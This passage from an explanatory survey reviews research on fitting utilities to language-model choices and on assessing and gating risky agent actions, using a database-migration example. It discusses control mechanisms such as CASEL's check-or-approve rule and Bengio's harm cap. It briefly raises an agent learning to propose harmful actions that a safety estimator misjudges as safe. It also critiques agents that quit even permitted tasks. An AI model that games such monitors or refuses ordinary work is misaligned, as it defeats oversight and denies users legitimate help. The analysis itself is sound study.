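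These predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also produced fewer cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in 25%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

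These results are good evidence of a consistent ranking, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain. For a company that values every euro equally, the gap between B and C is 39 times the gap between A and B. Twenty answers aren't enough to distinguish that from a gap five times as large, because the model would almost always choose B in both cases. Detecting the difference requires comparisons with outcomes in between.

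### Objections to forced choice

Multiple-choice answers can change when someone rephrases the question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that most evaluations of language models try only one phrasing. Mazeika and colleagues checked for the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding typos, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. However, none of these checks described the same outcome once as a gain and once as a loss, the change that affected people's answers in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment.

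Models can also favour an answer letter regardless of which outcome it labels. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a fixed letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, not evidence that it has no real preferences. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. Averaging over both orders, which turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split, also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

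The reply shows that choosing the same letter each time is compatible with meaningful preferences, but it doesn't establish that the agent is indifferent. The two options might be incomparable, and sums of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to tell which is true. Averaging treats indifference and incomparability alike. An auditor who needs to know whether an agent's preferences have gaps, as Thornley's proposal requires, would have to test small improvements, such as $3,005 against the car.

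### Choices between lotteries

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a party's election victory with victories by its individual candidates. An auditor cannot infer from this trend what share of a given model's choices expected utility would predict.

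Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, measured that share for six small open models. Each question offered two lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or $200 against a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to the models' choices, including linear, exponential and prospect-theory value functions, then tested the best-fitting one on new choices.

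| Model | Further training | Choices predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | following instructions | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | following instructions | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | step-by-step reasoning | 60.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a utility function is of little use in predicting the last model's choices. Even a correct model of noisy choices would mispredict some answers, so 93.9% is a close fit. But the function that achieved it combines a lottery's outcomes without giving each its own utility, so the fit alone doesn't prove that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows expected utility.

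A standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance missed these differences and rated all six models "average". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score also depended on the prompt. It was 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with one that encouraged risk and 15.9 with one that encouraged caution. An auditor therefore has to measure a model with the prompt the company will use. Wang and colleagues found that prompts changed the direction of a model's risk attitude but gave little control over its strength. Further training on choices generated from a specified utility function worked better.

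To test how models value delayed rewards, Mazeika and colleagues offered them a choice between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better than the constant discount factor of a standard MDP. On a hyperbolic curve, the value of a sum n months away is divided by 1 + hn. With h = 0.1, €100 now is worth more than €115 in two months, but €115 in 14 months is worth more than €100 in 12. An agent with such preferences may abandon its own plan as the dates approach. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so it can't show how common hyperbolic discounting is among models.

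### Risk attitudes across tasks

A measurement from one kind of task is more useful if it also holds in others. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models and 100 people on flying a drone, assigning priorities to patients and investing money. In each task, the participant first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose one of five responses, from cautious to aggressive. The rating and the choice together distinguish an agent that underestimates a danger from one that recognizes and accepts it.

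The table gives averages over the three tasks. The middle column shows how much a model's danger ratings varied when it faced the same situation again, as a percentage of the average rating. The last column shows how often the model made its most common choice among cases with similar ratings.

| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
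| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Sun and colleagues then ranked the models from most cautious to most aggressive, given the same perceived danger. Five of the six kept the same order in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the drone ranking's agreement with each of the other two was 1 without Grok 4 but only 0.33 with it. Excluding the one model that breaks the pattern makes it look stronger than it is, and five models is a small sample.

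Even for those five, the auditor learns only which models are more cautious than others. How sharply a model reacted to rising danger differed between tasks, so the auditor can't use its investment choices to predict the level of danger at which it would back up a database. Consistent behaviour also doesn't imply that a model maximizes expected utility. An agent that backs up whenever it rates the danger above a fixed level would be perfectly consistent, but it would ignore what a backup costs.

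### Stated and acted preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. These questions test what a model says it would choose, not how it acts. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 36.6%. After further training, the small model's survey answers matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly in 90.6% of cases, up from 73.2%, but it named its highest-utility option in only 30.0% of open questions.

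Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared survey answers with behaviour in games. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 kinds of survey task, such as dividing money with another person or paying to protect the environment. The models also played three games for up to five rounds against a partner whose strategy they knew:

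- In a public goods game, each contribution raises the players' total earnings but lowers the contributor's own.
- In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little together.
- In a common-pool game, both draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with one utility function:

U = θₘ · [(1 − θₐ) · own money + θₐ · partner's money] − θₑ · |difference in money| + θᵥ · environmental benefit.

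The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the partner's share of the weight on money.

Without special instructions, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the surveys, but almost none in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. In the last round of every game, the models earned more for themselves than the fit to their survey answers predicted. There were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain the whole difference between the surveys and the games.

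The effect of instructions varied by task. When a prompt told the models to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.95 in the surveys and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each instruction and each game, so other wordings might give different results.

### Preferences and planning errors

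An agent's choice can reflect its values or a flaw in its planning. Suppose an agent backs up the database before moving it. It may value a loss at €3,000 instead of €800. Or it may look only one step ahead, comparing €20 for a backup with €26 for a direct move and ignoring the €10.80 that the move will still cost after the backup.

A different offer can separate these explanations. If the agent can buy the backup and the move as one package for €30, there is no later step to overlook. The table gives the chance that each type of agent chooses the backup, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the same noise as before, T = €10:

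| Agent | Backup as a separate step | Backup and move as a package |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, a loss costs €800 | 38% | 38% |
| Looks one step ahead, a loss costs €800 | 65% | 38% |
| Plans ahead, a loss costs €3,000 | 98% | 98% |

Suppose the agent makes the separate backup but turns down the package. The probability of this is about 40% (0.65 × 0.62) for the short-sighted agent and about 2% for the agent that fears a €3,000 loss, so the evidence clearly favours short-sightedness over fear. But the agent in the first row would also behave this way 24% of the time, by making a backup it didn't prefer, so the auditor needs more observations to rule out an accident.

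Abels and colleagues apply the same reasoning to 500 versions of each game, which vary the number of rounds, the partner's strategy and the stakes. Their formula for the probability of an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of available actions. The term p_full(a) is the chance of choosing a if the agent considers all remaining rounds, and p_one(a) is the chance if it considers only the current one. The number ω is how often the agent plans only one round ahead, and ε is how often it picks at random. Other parameters allow for discounting, imprecise choices and a habit of repeating the last action. A Bayesian calculation estimates all of these together with the preference weights, so an uncertain explanation of the errors also makes the preferences uncertain.

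The combined model predicted held-out choices better than a perfect planner with the instructed preferences, and better than versions that estimated only the preferences or only the errors. Parameters from one game, used without adjustment, usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the perfect planner did. This suggests that an auditor would learn more from watching an agent work on similar tasks than from giving it a survey.

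Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is still not unique, because different mixtures of preferences and errors can explain the same choices. Their starting assumptions favour good planning, so where the data are unclear, the calculation tends to attribute behaviour to preferences. Because the partner is known, the setup also rules out wrong expectations about the partner, which could make an agent look selfish.

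### Following a given cost model

A company may care less about an agent's own preferences than about whether the agent can follow a cost model it is given. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel-planning tasks. The agent knows the price of each tool and has to complete a series of steps as cheaply as possible. Each basic tool performs one step and costs a random amount between 15 and 25. A combined tool performs several steps, and its price is the sum of the corresponding basic tools' prices, plus or minus a random amount.

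Qian and colleagues tested ten models on 381 requests and counted how often the agent used exactly the cheapest sequence of tools. For tasks with five steps, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 59.8% of cases, GLM-4.5 in 54.3%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 17.9%, GPT-4o in 13.7% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 9.7%. They tested the other five models on eight steps as well:

| Model | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
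| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.2% |
| Always take the tool with the lowest average cost | 10.8% | 3.4% |

One reason for the decline is the number of possible sequences. If a combined tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, an agent can complete five steps in 15 ways and eight steps in 127. Models that listed more of these sequences before choosing did better.

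Exact match counts a sequence as a failure even if it costs only slightly more than the cheapest one. GPT-5's eight-step sequences cost only 0.31 more than the cheapest on average, while eight basic tools together cost at least 120. All the models that Qian and colleagues tested for the effect of price differences chose better when the differences were larger. A company should therefore also look at how much an agent overspends.

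Changes during the task caused more errors. When prices changed without an announcement, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence about 20 percentage points less often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found it in 34.9% of cases. Banning a tool altered the cheapest sequence more than a price change did, but reduced accuracy less. Agents apparently had trouble noticing price changes as well as working out a new plan.

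All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents. Because the prices are random, a company can run the test on its own model with little risk that the model has memorized the answers. The company could also use an ordinary planner for the calculation, which can find the cheapest sequence with the Bellman equation without listing all 127.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

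Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had already divided decisions under uncertainty in this way. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model lists unknown factors that could affect the user's goal, with a few possible values for each.
2. It labels each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the labels into probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
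3. The program draws combinations of these values and pairs them with the available actions. The language model ranks the pairs in small groups, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the rankings into utilities.
4. The program calculates each action's expected utility and chooses the highest.

In the database example, the list of factors might include a hidden dependency, and the language model would have to rank cases such as "direct move, hidden dependency" and "backup first, no hidden dependency". The user can inspect every factor, probability and utility, which is harder when a model only recommends a plan.

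Liu and colleagues tested whether the system could choose which of up to seven fruits would earn a farmer the most next year, and which of up to seven shares would gain the most in December 2023. With GPT-4 as the language model, it chose correctly in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the share problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers, got 33.3% and 35.0% without the system, at a similar cost. Random guessing would get about 30%.

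The evidence is weaker than the number of problems suggests. The 120 problems of each kind are every possible selection of two or more items from the same seven fruits or shares, so one ranking of the seven determines every correct answer. The forecasts also contributed little. In a smaller version of the fruit test, replacing GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities reduced accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%. The advantage probably came mostly from making the model compare actions under specific conditions.

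Forecasts matter more for the database, where making a backup is better on average only if the chance of a hidden dependency is above 13.2%. A label such as "unlikely" could mean 10% or 15%, so it doesn't settle whether to make one. The utilities are also imprecise. GPT-4's rankings agreed with those of human judges, who were the paper's authors, on 70.4% of pairs, while the judges agreed with each other on 77.5%.

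Other systems now ask a language model directly for amounts, such as how much a person would pay for an item, and build a utility function from the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether a single utility function can reproduce such answers (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). They found large, persistent inconsistencies across six models in examples with flights, apartments and hotels.

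A model can rank options consistently and still fail this test. Suppose it estimates that the company would pay €20 for a copy of its database in the same building and another €30 to have that copy in another city instead. Those amounts add up to €50, but its direct estimate for a copy in another city is €90. Both methods rank the options in the same order. If the copy in another city costs €70, however, a program that adds the two amounts will reject it, while one that uses the direct estimate will buy it.

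## Assessing the risk of an agent's actions

A company that knows its own preferences and can predict its agent's choices still has to decide whether to let the agent act. To decide, it needs to work out what could go wrong, which depends on the servers, data and people involved as well as the agent.

### Scenarios, probabilities and damage

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define the risk of a course of action as the answer to three questions:

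- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- How bad are the consequences if it does happen?

Each scenario s has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

For moving the database directly, the list contains a 2% chance that the data are lost, at a cost of €800, and a 98% chance that they are safe, at no cost. For the backup plan, the probability of loss is 0.1%. A hazard is a source of danger, such as an old program that relies on the database's current location. The risk it creates depends on the safeguards, just as crossing the ocean is riskier in a rowboat than in a liner.

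Many people define risk as probability times consequence, or as the sum of these products when there are several scenarios. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this sum as the expected damage, often in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick find the definition misleading, because a 2% chance of losing €800 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €16 million both come to €16. They prefer a risk curve, which shows the probability of at least x in damage for every amount x. The direct move's curve lies above the backup plan's at every amount up to €800, so the direct move is riskier. But if the backup plan also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a €1 million lawsuit, the curves would cross, and neither plan would be riskier at every level of damage.

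An agent that maximizes expected utility also multiplies probabilities by consequences, but the objection to doing so doesn't apply if the consequences are measured in lost utility instead of euros or deaths, because utilities already include the owner's attitude to large losses. In *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (2014), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues matched different versions of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, Savage's theory and a later extension of Savage's. A risk report often has several readers with different utility functions, so a risk curve is still more useful to them than an average. Each reader can apply their own function to the curve, which can't be recovered from the average.

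The probabilities may be uncertain too. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something would happen if the agent repeated the same action many times, and "probability" for a degree of belief. For the direct move, the frequency of loss is 20% with a hidden dependency and zero without one. The company's 2% is an average of the two, weighted by its degrees of belief, and is not the frequency in either case. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition therefore gives each scenario a probability distribution over frequencies and replaces the single risk curve with a family of curves.

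Critics of an early study of reactor accidents objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that this is equally true of the alternatives to building reactors. They also add a category called "other" and use Bayes' theorem to estimate its frequency from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. For example, if an analyst starts by treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 98 moves without an unlisted accident, the chance of one in the next move is 1/(98 + 2), or 1%.

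This estimate is weaker than it looks because an unlisted accident goes on the list as soon as it happens, so the "other" category always has a count of zero. A company that had unlisted accidents in three of 98 moves and listed each one afterwards would still count zero, although the actual rate was about 3%. The record also doesn't show how bad the next unlisted accident would be.

### Preferences in a risk assessment

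The damage x already depends on preferences, because someone has to decide which losses count and how much. Kaplan and Garrick allow x to have several components, such as deaths and lost property, which give a surface instead of a curve. The company could list exposed addresses and hours offline separately and compare them only when it has to choose a plan.

Preferences also determine how much risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable by itself, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely at little cost. On this view, whether a 2% chance of losing the data is acceptable depends on whether reducing it to 0.1% is worth another €20. For a company that goes by average cost, the reduction is worth €20 only if losing the data would cost more than €1,053.

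The probabilities, finally, depend on what the agent will choose, so the predictive use of preference models is part of risk assessment. Suppose the agent chooses between the two plans by the Bradley–Terry formula with T = €10, as before. If it treats a loss as costing €800, it makes a backup 38% of the time, and the chance that the job ends in data loss is

0.38 × 0.1% + 0.62 × 2% ≈ 1.3%.

If it treats a loss as costing €3,000, it makes a backup almost 98% of the time, and the chance of data loss is about 0.15%. The servers and the plans are the same in both cases, but handing over the job is almost nine times as risky with the first agent.

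### Risk models of whole AI systems

Moving one database involves few scenarios, but a developer that releases a general-purpose AI system has to consider everything its users might do with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. Analysts can use a fault tree to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, or an event tree to work forwards from a first event to its possible results.

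Developers' safety frameworks mostly measure what a system can do and require safeguards once a test score passes a threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that such a score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. Harm also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and against what defences.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

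1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the larger range of possible harms.
2. Split each scenario into the number of people who would attempt it, the attempts each of them makes per year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which people make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
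5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a system reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The number of attackers and attempts are predictions of people's choices, so they rest on assumptions about what attackers want.

Analysts can combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability distribution of each quantity depends on the values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. The network can represent a shared cause, such as a faulty disk that could destroy two databases at once.

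The simulation is a Monte Carlo calculation. A program draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies frequency, probability and harm to get the damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution rather than a single number, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted. An analyst could use it to state with 90% confidence that the expected annual damage exceeds a certain amount.

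Errors in the inputs compound when the inputs are multiplied. If four inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, and their errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 9. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems of 2025 than in the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for a system that could reliably perform every task in the benchmarks.

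The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. Language models simulating experts produced a large number of estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk and narrower ranges, but they may agree simply because they run on the same language model. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers partly so that other experts can identify which estimates they dispute, which is hard when a report only calls a risk "significant".

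Even an accurate estimate would not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Aviation standards require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues give this limit as a model for AI, while Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of risk tolerance to policymakers.

Kaplan and Garrick hold that risks are acceptable only in return for benefits. A fixed threshold can still take benefits into account. For example, a regulator can weigh the benefits of flying when it sets one limit for all flights. This works less well for a general-purpose AI system, whose benefits vary much more between uses.

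### One severity scale for unlike harms

A model of economic damage can use dollars throughout, but comparing that damage with deaths or the loss of democratic institutions requires a common scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Over three rounds in late 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

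An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. If the thresholds for deaths and money are equally bad, one death is as bad as a loss of $100,000. A lower level, "substantial", covered 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty. An expert who uses the scale therefore in effect accepts two exchange rates that differ by a factor of ten.

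Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over the next five years if organizations and governments took no further measures against them. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. Adding these percentages would count some disasters more than once, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could come under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

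Two of the highest-rated risks show how much an average can conceal:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of a catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The average severities are identical, although the experts thought a catastrophe was more likely in the first case. The averages also depend on coding the levels as 1 to 5, just as totals of "low", "medium" and "high" labels depend on how the labels are coded. The confidence intervals describe the panel's average opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such opinions are not calibrated frequencies.

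A severity scale also determines whose harm counts. The list of 24 risks included harm to AI systems, but the scale had no category for it. Experts were told to adapt the category for human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main comparison.

### Deciding which actions to check

Ratings like these may help a government or a developer set priorities, but an agent needs a rule for its next command. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, it estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the option m with the lowest value of

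J(m) = γ(m) · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m).

Here γ(m) is the share of errors that remain after option m, k(m) is the computation it uses and q(m) is the burden of interrupting someone. The weights λ and μ convert k(m) and q(m) into the same unit as harm. The options include running the action directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and asking a person for approval. The agent can use the sandbox only if it can undo the action or try it out first, and it can ask for approval only if the action is hard or impossible to undo.

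Suppose three actions each have a 20% chance of being wrong. With Zhang and colleagues' standard values for the other quantities, the options compare as follows:

| Action | p · c | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (c = 0.1) | 0.02 | **0.020** | 0.028 | – | – |
| Reversible edit (c = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.062 | **0.048** | – |
| Irreversible payment (c = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

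A rule that considered only the probability of an error would treat all three alike.

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules in 20 simulations, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. The rules in the table used the same amount of computing. A serious side effect is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45.

| How the rule chooses what to check | Tasks with a serious side effect | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
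|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability times consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a running total | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

The best rule depends on what the company most wants to reduce. Ranking actions by consequence gives the fewest tasks with serious side effects, while ranking them by the product gives the lowest average harm. CASEL causes almost as little harm as ranking by the product, with about 30% fewer requests for approval.

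The running total is optional and off in the standard version. It adds up p · c for every action that the agent runs directly and requires a check on any action that would push the total over a budget. Adding these values is reasonable because expected harms add up even when the actions depend on each other. In the simulation, however, a full budget led to checks on low-risk actions late in a task, which increased harm for the same total amount of computation.

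The results also depend heavily on the estimates of consequence. When Zhang and colleagues halved them, the share of tasks with a serious side effect rose from 7.02% to 18.8%, compared with 16.6% when they halved the probabilities. One reason may be that the simulation allowed approval only for actions with an estimated consequence of at least 0.55, and a halved estimate can't exceed 0.5 because the scale ends at 1. That limit also means that all losses above the scale's highest level count as equally bad. Because the simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, it can rank the rules under those assumptions but can't show how much harm they would prevent in practice.

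### Letting the agent quit

A simpler safeguard is to tell the agent that it may stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. In one task, the agent had to send all of a user's Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Across three versions of the prompt, the researchers either did not mention quitting, told the agent that it could quit, or told it when it must quit.

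Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the detailed instruction raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the detailed instruction, but the models differed a lot:

| Model | Safety before → after | Helpfulness before → after | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
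| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

An agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points for safety, so one that always quit at once would have a perfect safety score. The evidence that quitting is worthwhile therefore depends on the helpfulness scores. Claude 4 Sonnet's helpfulness score hardly fell although it quit most tasks, but that score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The tasks were also designed to go wrong, and an agent that quit as often on ordinary tasks would be much less useful.

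The safety scores also reflect preferences about severity. A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both get 1 point, and a financial loss counts as severe from $1,000. So a likely loss of $900 gets the same score as a possible loss of $900,000.

The detailed instruction requires the agent to quit if every available action might have bad consequences. In the database example, both plans can lose the data, so the agent would have to quit every time. Quitting might be right for an irreversible payment, but here the company would have to approve each database move itself. Leaving the database on an old server also has risks, and the instruction doesn't require the agent to compare them with the risks of moving it.

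### The worst theory that is still plausible

An agent could instead refuse an action only if the probability of harm is above a cap. But this probability may depend on facts the agent doesn't know. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' predictions can be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction cannot be lower than the correct one, but it may come from a member whose theory fits the evidence poorly.

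Their rule therefore considers only theories that are still plausible:

1. Rank the theories by their probability given the evidence so far.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more likely ones.
3. Work out the probability of harm from the proposed action under each theory on the list, and take the highest.
4. Reject the action if this number is above the cap.

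Let δ be the error rate that the company accepts. If the threshold α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the probability that this theory stays on the list forever is at least 1 − δ. As long as it is on the list, the true probability of harm can't exceed the number from step 3.

In the database example, the two theories are that there is a hidden dependency, which starts at 10%, and that there is none. Suppose the company sets a cap of 5% and an error rate of 10%. The threshold must then be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so that the guarantee holds whichever theory is true, and the company chooses 0.009. A scan has the same error rates as before:

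| Evidence | Chance of a dependency | Average chance of loss | Highest chance under a plausible theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| One clean scan | 1.2% | 0.24% | 20% |
| Two independent clean scans | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0% |

A rule that used the average would permit the direct move from the start. Bengio and colleagues' rule forbids it until the second clean scan lowers the dependency's probability below 0.9%. The backup plan has at most a 1% chance of loss, so the rule allows it throughout. The two scans have to be independent, so running the same program twice would not count if it missed the same dependency both times.

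In this example, if there is a dependency, the rule wrongly drops it as soon as clean scans outnumber flags by two. Even with unlimited scans, the probability that this ever happens is (1/9)², or about 1.2%, well below the 10% the guarantee allows.

The guarantee doesn't cover theories with a lower starting probability. If the theory that the disk is failing started at 5%, the threshold would have to be below 0.005. A theory that nobody has thought of starts at zero, so no threshold is low enough. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category could give such a theory some probability, but the agent would still need to know how likely harm is if the theory is true.

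Capping the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, has a 64% chance of causing harm at least once. CASEL addresses this by keeping a running total, but doing so made the results worse in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated game with ten slot machines, in which a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion and ends the game. With a very low threshold, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a threshold close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule comes with a guarantee, but the test doesn't show that it offers a better trade-off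 than the average.

A real agent would also need to estimate the probabilities of a huge number of theories, and its estimates could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues ask how developers could prevent an agent from learning to propose harmful actions that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. They leave the definition of harm open, so the company has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

### Caps and expected losses

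A cap on the probability of harm makes no use of how bad the harm is. If the same rule covered a lost database and a misspelt file name, it would forbid a 6% chance of either and permit a 4% chance of either. Minimizing expected cost requires no cap, but it does require a price for each loss. The next table shows the largest loss at which the direct move still has the lower expected cost:

| Evidence | Direct move is cheaper if a loss costs less than | Average chance, 5% cap | Worst plausible theory, 5% cap |
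|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | €1,053 | permits it | forbids it |
| One clean scan | about €8,600 | permits it | forbids it |
| Two independent clean scans | about €76,800 | permits it | permits it |

If a loss costs €800, an agent that minimizes expected cost always moves the database directly. If a loss costs between €8,600 and €76,800, the agent makes a backup until it has two clean scans, as Bengio and colleagues' rule requires. If a loss costs €1 million, the agent makes a backup even after two clean scans, although the rule would permit a direct move. In this example, the cap and the threshold therefore have the same effect as pricing a loss at between €8,600 and €76,800, which may surprise a company that hasn't chosen a price.

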